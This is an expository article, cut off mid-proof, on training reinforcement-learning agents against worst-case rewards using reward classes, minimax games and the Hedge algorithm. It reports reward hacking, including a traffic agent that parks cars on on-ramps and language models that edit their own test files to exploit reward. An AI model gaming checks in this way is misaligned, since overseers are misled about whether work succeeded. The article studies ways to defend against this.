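# Training agents against worst-case rewards with no-regret learning

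## Background: agents, rewards, games and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward function by hand or fit it to human judgments. If the function differs even slightly from what the designers want, the agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly.

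One family of remedies replaces the single reward function with a reward class, the set of all reward functions that might be the right one. The trainer looks for behavior that scores well even under the function in the class that is worst for it. This search is a game between a policy player, who chooses how the agent behaves to raise the score, and a reward player, who picks a function from the class to lower it. Both players can find their moves with algorithms from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions under losses that an opponent may control.

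### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. At step $t$ the agent sees state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives reward $R(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state.

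A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy as

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on all steps add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

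The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on a state-action pair. Its formula is the one above with $R(s_t,a_t)$ replaced by an indicator that equals 1 when the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$, and 0 otherwise. Every visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so grouping the sum by pairs gives

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \langle \mu_\pi, R\rangle.$$

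The return is the inner product of an occupancy vector, which describes behavior, and a reward vector. For example, a delivery robot that loads parcels at step 0 and drives at every later step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, has occupancy 0.1 on loading and 0.9 on driving. If the reward is 0 for loading and 2 for driving, the return is 1.8. If the designer raises the reward for driving to 3, the new return of 2.7 can be computed without running the robot again.

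Only some vectors are occupancy measures. The share of time in a state must equal what the starting distribution puts there plus the discounted inflow from other states:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

These are the Bellman flow equations. They are linear, and with finitely many states and actions their nonnegative solutions form a convex polytope (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Conversely, every feasible occupancy measure belongs to some policy, a standard fact that *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) recover that policy by dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state $s$. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in a convex set on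 which the return is linear. The return is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because a different action now changes which states come later.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a function that designers use in place of the true reward $R$, which they cannot write down or measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy $\pi$ with a lower true reward than a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that is, when $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this condition to define a class of reward functions.

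Their traffic case shows the problem. In a simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time. The proxy is average speed, one of nine deliberately flawed rewards introduced in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In ordinary driving, the two rewards rise and fall together. But an agent trained on average speed learned to park its cars across the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely, which raised the average even though the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the reference policy, −57.38 for this agent and −0.93 for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

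Language models also exploit imperfect rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is an environment where a model can edit both its solution and the files that test it. Some models converged on exploiting the reward during training, and this was much more common when they had first been trained on a small amount of data with bad demonstrations.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a strict standard, it is close to impossible to design a proxy that is always safe. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose that cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1 each, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks it below, by 1 to 2. Over the set of all stochastic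 policies, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This is because if two nonconstant linear functions on the polytope of occupancy measures do not increase in the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

The standard is strict, since it counts a reversed ranking of two nearly equal policies as much as a blocked on-ramp. Comparing policies with a reference policy is closer to what a designer worries about. Still, the result means that designers cannot expect leaving out a few details of the true reward to be usually harmless.

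### Which uncertainty is at stake

Most work called robust reinforcement learning addresses uncertainty about transitions rather than rewards. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) defines a robust policy in the usual way, as one that maximizes return under the worst transition probabilities in some set. The typical concern is that a simulator's physics are slightly wrong. Some models include both kinds of uncertainty. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), for example, sets separate budgets for deviations in transitions and rewards. Regan and Boutilier noted in 2012 that work on algorithms had concentrated on transitions. Yet engineers can estimate transitions from data, whereas nobody can observe a reward function outside of simple, measurable tasks.

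The two doubts also differ mathematically. The polytope of occupancy measures does not depend on the reward, so when only the reward changes, the return stays linear separately in the policy player's choice and the reward player's choice. Changing the transition probabilities does change the polytope, and the return of a fixed policy varies nonlinearly with those probabilities.

Corrupted observations are a further problem. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has one module that disturbs the state or reward the agent sees, one that disturbs its actions, and one that changes the environment, including the reward function. The first module covers errors such as a sensor reporting 3 when the correct reward is 2. In the traffic case, the simulator reported average speed accurately, but average speed was the wrong thing to maximize.

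### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum matrix game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The entry where they meet is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses. Suppose the delivery robot has two policies, and its designers consider two reward functions possible, one that values speed and one that values care. Each entry is then the return of one policy under one reward function.

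| | Speed reward | Care reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 1 | 0 |
| Careful policy | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. When both players use pure strategies, each does better by moving second. If the policy player commits first, the most it can guarantee is 0.25, by choosing the careful policy. If the reward player commits first, it chooses the care reward, which limits the robot to 0.5.

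A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or columns. Suppose the policy player drives fast with probability 0.2 and carefully with probability 0.8. Its expected return is $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.25 = 0.4$ under the speed reward and $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$ under the care reward, so mixing raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.4. If the reward player also mixes, with probability 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on care, both policies have an expected return of 0.4, so the policy player can do no better.

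John von Neumann proved that the two guarantees always meet. For any finite matrix $U$ of payoffs to the row player,

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\; p^\top U q \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p}\; p^\top U q \;=\; v,$$

where $p$ and $q$ range over mixed strategies. This is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the game value, here 0.4. With mixing, it no longer matters who commits first. A pair of strategies that secures $v$ for both sides is an equilibrium: neither player gains by deviating alone. The second mover, incidentally, never needs to mix. As Schapire and Bechara (2018), in *COS 511*, point out, the payoff is linear in its strategy once the other side is fixed, so some single row or column is already a best response.

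Linear programming finds equilibrium strategies when the matrix is small and known. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) points out that the matrix may be unknown or too large, or that the opponent may play worse than optimally, in which case equilibrium play misses possible gains. Size alone is a serious problem for agents, since 20 states with 4 actions in each give $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 trillion rows. Freund and Schapire instead proposed playing the game repeatedly and learning. They also gave a short new proof of von Neumann's theorem, and the same argument shows how to get a robust policy from low regret.

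### Online learning and the Hedge algorithm

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, describes the protocol. In each of $T$ rounds a learner outputs a choice, here a distribution $q_t$ over $k$ options. An opponent then reveals a loss $\ell_t(j)$ between 0 and 1 for every option $j$, and the learner pays the average loss under $q_t$. Nothing restricts how the losses arise, and the opponent may set them after seeing $q_t$. No learner can guarantee a small total loss under such conditions, so the theory measures a difference, the online regret:

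$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} q_t(j)\,\ell_t(j) \;-\; \min_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(j).$$

Regret compares an algorithm's total loss with that of the best single option in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by $T$ tends to zero or below, whatever the losses.

Mixing is essential here too. If the learner puts all its weight on one of two options each round, the opponent can give that option a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds, the learner's total loss is $T$, while the better option's total loss is at most $T/2$.

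Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, starts from the uniform distribution and shrinks each option's probability according to its latest loss:

$$q_{t+1}(j) = \frac{q_t(j)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(j)}}{\sum_i q_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast Hedge reacts to losses. Suppose the reward player in the robot game runs Hedge with $\eta = \ln 2$, so that a full unit of loss halves an option's weight. Its loss on each reward function is the robot's return under that function. The policy player plays a best response each round.

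In round 1 the reward player puts a weight of 0.5 on both speed and care. Against this mixture the fast policy earns 0.5 and the careful policy earns 0.375, so the robot drives fast. The losses are 1 for speed and 0 for care. The weight on speed therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the weight on care stays at 0.5. After normalizing, the weights are 0.333 on speed and 0.667 on care.

In round 2 the careful policy is the better reply, earning 0.417 rather than 0.333. The reward player's losses are now 0.25 for speed and 0.5 for care. Multiplying the current weights by $2^{-0.25} = 0.841$ and $2^{-0.5} = 0.707$ gives 0.280 and 0.471, or 0.373 and 0.627 after normalizing. The first update overshot the equilibrium mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, and the second moved partway back. Over the two rounds the reward player has lost $0.5 + 0.417 = 0.917$. Always choosing care would have lost 0.5, so the online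 regret is 0.417.

Hedge needs the loss of every option in every round, including those it barely plays. A reward player can get these losses with little computation, because a single occupancy measure gives the return under each of the $k$ reward functions as one inner product.

With $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln k/T}$, Hedge's regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln k}$. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 215, or 0.021 per round. For 1,000 options, it is about 372, or 0.037 per round, so having 100 times as many options less than doubles the bound.

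The proof in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) tracks the total weight of all options before normalizing. Each option's weight starts at 1, and a loss of $\ell$ multiplies it by $(1-\epsilon)^{\ell}$. This is the same update with $e^{-\eta}$ written as $1-\epsilon$.

1. The total starts at $k$. It cannot end below the weight of the best option, $(1-\epsilon)^{L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that option's cumulative loss.
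2. In a round where the learner's expected loss is $F_t$, the total shrinks to at most $1-\epsilon F_t$ times its former size. Large losses for the learner therefore drag the total down toward the floor in step 1.
3. Taking logarithms and summing over rounds gives, for $\epsilon$ below one half, a regret of at most $\ln k/\epsilon + 2\epsilon T$.

The first term grows if the algorithm reacts slowly, and the second grows if it reacts fast. Setting $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln k/(2T)}$ balances them and gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2T\ln k}$. Orabona obtains half this constant with a finer analysis.

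*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on regret of order $\sqrt{T\log k}$ in the worst case. It also notes that a decreasing step size keeps this rate when $T$ is not known in advance, and that the bound is often pessimistic on easier loss sequences.

### Three uses of the word "regret"

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best action in the same state of the world. In 1957 James Hannan extended the comparison to a sequence of games, which led to online regret. Savage's version is still used as a decision criterion, and in reinforcement learning the term has another sense.

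Online regret compares a player's performance over a whole sequence of $T$ rounds with the performance of one fixed choice over the same rounds.

Minimax regret, by contrast, is a criterion for choosing a single policy when the reward is unknown. Regan and Boutilier define a policy's regret under a given reward as the gap between its return and that of the best policy for that reward. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over the reward class is smallest. The maximin criterion instead maximizes the worst return. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two, though they agree only in special cases. In the robot example, the maximin policy drives fast with probability 0.2 and guarantees a return of 0.4, while the minimax-regret policy drives fast with probability 0.6. The minimax-regret policy's return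 is never more than 0.3 below that of the best policy for the actual reward, but it can drop to 0.2.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward, and "regret" means a policy's shortfall from the optimal policy for that reward. For example, the careful policy has a shortfall of 0.75 under the speed reward. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines regret as expected suboptimality over a single episode, while studies of learning speed add it up over many episodes.

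One of these quantities can be small while another is large. If both players in the robot game repeat their equilibrium mixtures, every policy earns 0.4 in every round, so the policy player's online regret is zero. But if the speed reward is the true one, the policy player's mixture falls 0.6 short of the optimum.

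## The reward-selection game and what counts as robust

In the general form of the robot game, the policy player chooses an occupancy measure $\mu$ from the polytope $\mathcal{K}$ of feasible ones, and the reward player chooses a reward function $r$ from the reward class $\mathcal{R}$. The payoff to the policy player is the return $\langle\mu,r\rangle$, which is linear in each player's choice. The maximin policy solves

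$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{K}}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\langle\mu,r\rangle.$$

Suppose a delivery robot again has a fast policy and a careful one, but its designers are now unsure whether to reward speed or safety.

| | Speed reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 1 | 0 |
| Careful policy | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the robot drives fast with probability $p$, it earns $0.2+0.8p$ under the speed reward and $0.6(1-p)$ under the safety reward. The first return rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at $p=2/7$. The robot then earns $3/7$, about 0.43, under either reward. The reward player can limit the robot to the same return by putting weight $3/7$ on speed and $4/7$ on safety, because both policies earn $3/7$ under that mixture.

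### When the order of moves does not matter

Von Neumann's theorem extends from finite matrices to this game. If $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are both convex and compact (closed and bounded), then

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{K}}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\langle\mu,r\rangle=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{K}}\langle\mu,r\rangle.$$

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that the polytope $\mathcal{K}$ always meets the condition. Its convexity means that an agent can achieve a weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures. Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe a mixed policy that does this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent flips a biased coin once, at the start, and then follows one of the two policies to the end. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove the swap for convex sets of rewards in *Solving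 Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. They also show that when the set is compact as well, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves the best worst-case return, so memory brings no advantage.

A finite class is not convex, which affects the right-hand side of the equation. If the reward player must choose speed or safety alone, its better choice is safety, and the robot then earns 0.6, well above $3/7$. Allowing weighted averages of the two rewards lowers this value to $3/7$. The maximin policy stays the same, because a reward player that moves second never needs to mix.

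The argument fails if the policy player chooses a parameter that sets action probabilities. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and turns left at each with probability $\theta$. One reward function gives 1 for two left turns and the other gives 1 for two right turns, so the expected returns are $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. The highest guaranteed return, or max-min value, is 0.25, at $\theta=0.5$. But against any fixed mixture of the two rewards, either $\theta=0$ or $\theta=1$ gives at least 0.5, and the min-max value is 0.5. The theorem does not apply because the return is not linear in $\theta$, even though the range of $\theta$ is convex.

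Flipping a coin at the start between "always left" and "always right" would guarantee 0.5. A full table of action probabilities would too, since the robot reaches a different second junction after each first turn and can repeat the turn it made. A full table can produce every occupancy measure, so the two values agree again. But averaging two tables entry by entry does not average their occupancy measures. The average of the "always left" and "always right" tables is $\theta=0.5$ everywhere, which earns only 0.25. An algorithm that relies on averaging therefore has to average occupancy measures or draw one policy at the start.

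### A robot among hidden sensors

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied this game with costs in place of rewards. A robot has to cross a mapped building to reach a goal while an opponent watches through fixed sensors that the robot cannot detect. Each sensor placement gives a cost vector, with extra cost wherever a sensor can see. The robot's planner is given the list of possible cost vectors but not the opponent's choice.

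Written for rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, their solution is a linear program:

$$\max_{z,\,\mu\in\mathcal{K}}\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad z\le\langle\mu,r_j\rangle \;\text{ for } j=1,\dots,k.$$

Here $z$ is the guaranteed return, and the constraints keep it at or below the return under every reward. The variables are $z$ and one occupancy per state-action pair, so the program does not have to list the enormous number of deterministic policies. Its dual, the companion program that every linear program has, gives the opponent's optimal mixture and a value function for playing against that mixture.

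Acting greedily on that value function does not solve the problem, because it gives a deterministic best response to the opponent's mixture, which can be far from robust. In the delivery example, both pure policies are best responses to the mixture of $3/7$ and $4/7$, but driving fast guarantees 0 and driving carefully guarantees 0.2. Finding the worst-case reward and then training on it alone may therefore fail to give the maximin policy.

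In a hall at Carnegie Mellon University set up for laser tag with overturned tables, the opponent could place a sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. The optimal plan randomized over routes to three goals. The opponent's optimal strategy put weights of 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28 on four placements and the small remainder on others. A commercial solver took 57 seconds on a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 placements, but almost two and a half hours on a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements. McMahan and colleagues therefore developed faster algorithms based on best responses.

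The model assumes that the robot never observes which cost vector is active, so its policies can't make the robot turn back after seeing a camera in a corridor. If the robot could observe costs, the problem would become a partially observable Markov decision process. The active cost vector would be a hidden state, each cost incurred would give information about it, and good behavior would depend on the history of observations. Such problems are generally hard to solve, whereas the linear program takes polynomial time. The assumption is harmless when observations come too late to use, for example if a robot that detects a sensor has already lost.

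An agent with an uncertain reward therefore gets no evidence about the right reward while it acts. If the delivery robot instead learned the right reward before setting out, it would earn 1 under speed and 0.6 under safety, so its guarantee would rise from 0.43 to 0.6. An agent that can ask its designers questions has a harder problem than the one solved here, but it may also have a better solution.

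The game applies even without a real opponent. McMahan and colleagues imagine a competition for welding robots with three judges, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision. Any one judge can eliminate a robot, so a contestant needs the maximin policy, which maximizes the lowest of the three scores.

### Maximin return and the bleak reward

Having three judges with a veto is a special situation. In others, the worst return may be the wrong thing to look at. Three common criteria fit into one formula:

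$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{K}}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big[\langle\mu,r\rangle-b(r)\big].$$

The benchmark $b(r)$ is zero for maximin return. For minimax regret, it is $V^*(r)$, the return of the best policy for $r$. For worst-case advantage over an expert, it is $\langle\mu_E,r\rangle$, the return of an expert whose occupancy measure is $\mu_E$. The table applies each criterion to the delivery robot, with an expert who drives fast half the time and so earns 0.6 under speed and 0.3 under safety. Each pair of numbers gives the result under the speed reward, then the safety reward.

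| Criterion | Probability of driving fast | Return | Shortfall from best policy | Advantage over expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 2/7 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.17 | −0.17, 0.13 |
| Minimax regret | 4/7 | 0.66, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.06, −0.04 |
| Advantage over expert | 1/2 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0, 0 |

Without a benchmark, a single reward function under which every policy does badly can determine the outcome. Suppose the designers add a third reward function that gives 0.1 whatever the robot does. Every $p$ up to $5/6$ now guarantees 0.1 and no policy guarantees more, so maximin no longer distinguishes between those values of $p$. If the new reward function instead gives 0.05 for driving fast and 0.1 for driving carefully, maximin selects the careful policy outright because of that 0.05 difference, even though the differences under the other two reward functions are much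 larger.

Maximin is also sensitive to where each reward function has its zero. Adding 1 to the safety reward in every state does not change which policies are safer, but it raises the returns under safety to 1 and 1.6, and the maximin policy then always drives fast. Designers who use this criterion therefore need rewards that are comparable in absolute terms, which is hard to achieve when they are unsure of the reward. Adding a constant does not affect the other two benchmarks, but they still depend on the units. For example, doubling the safety reward lowers the minimax-regret probability of driving fast from $4/7$ to $2/5$.

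Hopeless cases took over training in an experiment with uncertain environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes that an adversary selected. When the adversary looked for mazes with low returns, about 80 percent of its collection in most runs consisted of mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of the mazes the ordinary generator produced. The agents did poorly even in easy mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from. The adversary was choosing mazes rather than reward functions, but it would favor a bleak reward function for the same reason, since both keep returns low whatever the agent does.

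### Minimax regret and its price

A reward function under which every policy does badly doesn't change the minimax-regret choice, because even the best policy does badly under it. With the extra reward that gives 0.05 or 0.1, no policy falls more than 0.05 short of the best, so the minimax-regret policy still drives fast with probability $4/7$. Regan and Boutilier prefer the criterion because it penalizes a policy under a reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that function. It also guarantees, in the example, that no policy beats the chosen one by more than $12/35$, or about 0.34, whichever of the two rewards is right.

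No policy can reduce that figure to zero here, because the robot does not know the reward. In the maze experiments the mouse could see the maze, so a perfect policy would have no shortfall in any maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any distribution of mazes. When the reward stays hidden, conflict between the candidate rewards limits how strong the guarantee can be.

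The conflict can also hide other faults. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes that minimax regret does not distinguish between policies with the same largest shortfall, even if they differ greatly in common situations. If the conflict between speed and safety forces a shortfall of 0.34, a policy may needlessly lose 0.3 under some third reward and still count as optimal. Maximin likewise does not distinguish between policies with the same worst-case return.

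Another complaint is that minimax regret depends on policies that nobody would use. If the robot also has a crawling policy, which earns −1 under speed and 0.9 under safety, the benchmark for safety rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The minimax-regret policy never crawls, but its probability of driving fast falls from $4/7$ to $5/14$. The maximin policy does not change.

The price in computation is higher still. For a short list of rewards, minimax regret is easy: ordinary planning gives $V^*(r_j)$ for each one, and a linear program like the one for the hidden sensors does the rest. Trouble starts when the class is a polytope described by inequalities, such as an upper and lower bound on the reward of every state-action pair. For maximin, the reward player's problem is then a linear program. For minimax regret, the reward player maximizes

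$$V^*(r)-\langle\mu,r\rangle,$$

which is convex in $r$, because $V^*$ is the maximum of many linear functions. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and there may be far too many corners to check. With 20 states and 4 actions, bounds on each reward give $2^{80}$ corners, about $10^{24}$.

The delivery example shows why averaging rewards doesn't help this reward player. Under the average of the two rewards with weights $3/7$ and $4/7$, both policies earn the same, so neither has any shortfall. If the player instead draws one of the two rewards at random with the same weights, the expected shortfall is 0.34.

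Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy over such a polytope is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every instance. Regan and Boutilier (2010) show in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that the problem takes polynomial time when there are few nondominated policies, meaning policies that are best for some reward in the class. Only these policies matter as benchmarks. In their tests with 64 states, the average number of nondominated policies was about 2 when the reward had two dimensions and about 6,100 when it had eight.

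In practice, researchers often estimate the benchmark $V^*(r)$ instead of calculating it exactly. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a second policy on whatever reward the adversary proposes and use its return as the estimate. If the second policy has not learned well, the method underestimates the shortfall and may miss the worst-case reward. Work on the exact problem continues, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to finite sets of decision processes that may differ in their rewards, transitions and starting states.

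### Worst-case advantage over an expert

Comparing the agent with an expert, rather than with the best possible policy, makes the computation easy again. The benchmark $\langle\mu_E,r\rangle$ is linear in $r$, so the payoff becomes $\langle\mu-\mu_E,r\rangle$ and the game is again linear on both sides. The criterion comes from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), which assumes that the reward is a weighted average of known features, such as speed or the absence of collisions, with unknown nonnegative weights.

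The game value is never negative. Syed and Schapire show this by letting the reward player move first. For any fixed reward function, the best policy earns at least as much as the expert, so the min-max value is at least zero, and by the minimax theorem so is the max-min value. In the delivery example the value is exactly zero, because any change that gains speed over this expert loses safety. If a worse expert earned only 0.4 under speed and 0.2 under safety, the robot could beat it by $1/7$ under both rewards by driving fast with probability $3/7$.

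Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm, which matches the expert's average features, copied this behavior, while the game-based policy drove at medium speed with no collisions. Another expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, causing 1.1 per second. The game-based policy kept the top speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second, which is still high. It could not slow down without doing worse than the expert under a reward that counts only speed. Without an expert, the criterion becomes maximin return, and the policy drove at medium speed with no collisions. A bad expert can therefore lead to a worse policy than no expert, even though the guarantee relative to that expert holds.

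The result also depends on what the designers know about the features. Using nonnegative weights requires knowing which features are good and which are bad, such as speed and collisions. Designers who are unsure can include each feature together with its negative. Any departure from the expert's average features then scores worse than the expert under one of the two signs, so the game value is zero and the agent can only imitate the expert.

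### Ignoring probabilities

None of the three criteria uses the probability that a reward function is correct. Suppose the designers are 90 percent sure that speed is the right reward. Under their beliefs, the expected return is 0.9 for the fast policy, 0.24 for the careful policy and 0.43 for the maximin policy. Choosing the maximin policy over the fast one therefore lowers the expected return by more than half to protect against a 10 percent chance that speed is the wrong reward.

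The Bayesian alternative is to put a probability distribution on the rewards and maximize the expected return. Since returns are linear in the reward, this is ordinary planning with the average reward function, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. The delivery robot would always drive fast if the probability that speed is the right reward exceeds $3/7$, and always drive carefully if it is lower. But if it drives fast and safety turns out to be the right reward, it earns nothing.

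Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue for a middle way. They criticize worst-case methods as overly conservative, with the example of a robot that avoids a patch of red floor because it could be lava. They also consider pure averaging reckless in a car that meets an unknown object on the road. Their objective is

$$\lambda\cdot\text{expected return}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{average return in the worst tail},$$

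where the tail is, say, the worst 5 percent of the probability distribution over rewards. The second term is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, and a linear program again finds the best policy.

One experiment used a factory machine whose parts are expensive to replace. Neglecting the machine usually costs little but occasionally a great deal, especially when the machine is old. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced any parts. With $\lambda=0$, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages of aging, and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly reduced the expected return but made losses in the tail much smaller.

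In the delivery example, with 90 percent of the weight on speed and a tail of one tenth, the worst-tail average equals the worst return. The robot follows the maximin policy for $\lambda$ below about 0.48 and always drives fast above it. Designers have to choose $\lambda$ by judgment, and a small change near this threshold can switch the policy.

The two views are closely related, because the worst-tail average is the value of a reward-selection game in which the reward player's weight on each reward can be at most that reward's probability divided by the size of the tail. With a tail of one half, the weight on safety can be at most $0.1/0.5=0.2$, so driving fast guarantees 0.8 and is the robust choice. Designers who trust their probabilities can build these limits into the reward class and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

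Regan and Boutilier point out that minimax regret bounds the loss for every reward in the class and needs no prior distribution over rewards. When the probabilities come from solid data and mistakes do little harm, averaging or a mild tail penalty seems better. Optimizing for the worst case is easiest to justify when one bad outcome would be intolerable and the probabilities are little more than guesses.

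### When the true reward is not in the class

These guarantees cover only rewards in the class and their weighted averages. In the traffic case, a class containing only different ways of rewarding highway speed would not have protected against blocked on-ramps, which score well under all of those rewards.

If the true reward differs from some reward in the class by at most $\varepsilon$ on every state-action pair, the return of every policy changes by at most $\varepsilon$, because the entries of an occupancy measure add up to one. A guaranteed return of 0.43 becomes $0.43-\varepsilon$. An advantage over an expert can shrink by up to $2\varepsilon$, since both returns can change by $\varepsilon$. Syed and Schapire, and Abbeel and Ng, both include a similar error term in their results. But $\varepsilon$ must cover the largest error on any state-action pair, so the bound is weak if the class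 omits a side effect that causes a very large error in even a few states.

Zhou and Li relax the requirement that the class contain the true reward. It need only contain a reward function that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but checking it requires already knowing which policies are acceptable. They use demonstrations to choose the candidates, keeping all rewards under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as possible.

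A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it can also make the worst case less useful for choosing a policy. Gadot and colleagues examine the common practice of letting the reward player set the reward in each state independently, which makes dynamic programming possible. If the uncertainty is actually linked across states, this adds many combinations that the designers never considered plausible, and the resulting policy can be far too cautious. At the extreme, the class of all reward functions between −1 and 1 contains any true reward on that scale, but it also contains the function that is −1 everywhere. Every policy therefore has a worst-case return of −1, and maximin ranks them all equally. A policy does at least as well as an expert under every reward in this class only if it has the same occupancy measure as the expert.

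## How low regret yields a robust policy

A linear program finds the maximin policy exactly, but solving it requires holding the whole environment and every candidate reward in memory, and repeated play needs less memory. In each of $T$ rounds, the reward player picks a reward $r_t$ from the class, the policy player picks a policy with occupancy measure $\mu_t$, and the payoff is the return $\langle\mu_t,r_t\rangle$. If both players keep their online regret low, the average of the $T$ policies has a worst-case return close to the best possible.

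### The theorem and its proof

Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the occupancy measures over all rounds and $\bar r$ the average of the rewards. The two online regrets are

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}_T=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal K}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu,r_t\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t,r_t\rangle,\qquad \text{Reg}^{r}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t,r_t\rangle-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t,r\rangle.$$

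The policy player's regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned against the same rewards. The reward player's regret is how much lower the best fixed reward would have kept the total return. With $v$ for the game value, the theorem states that

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar\mu,r\rangle\;\ge\; v-\frac{\text{Reg}^{\pi}_T+\text{Reg}^{r}_T}{T}.$$

The proof takes five steps.

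1. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the worst-case return of the average policy, $\min_r\langle\bar\mu,r\rangle$, equals $\frac1T\min_r\sum_t\langle\mu_t,r\rangle$.
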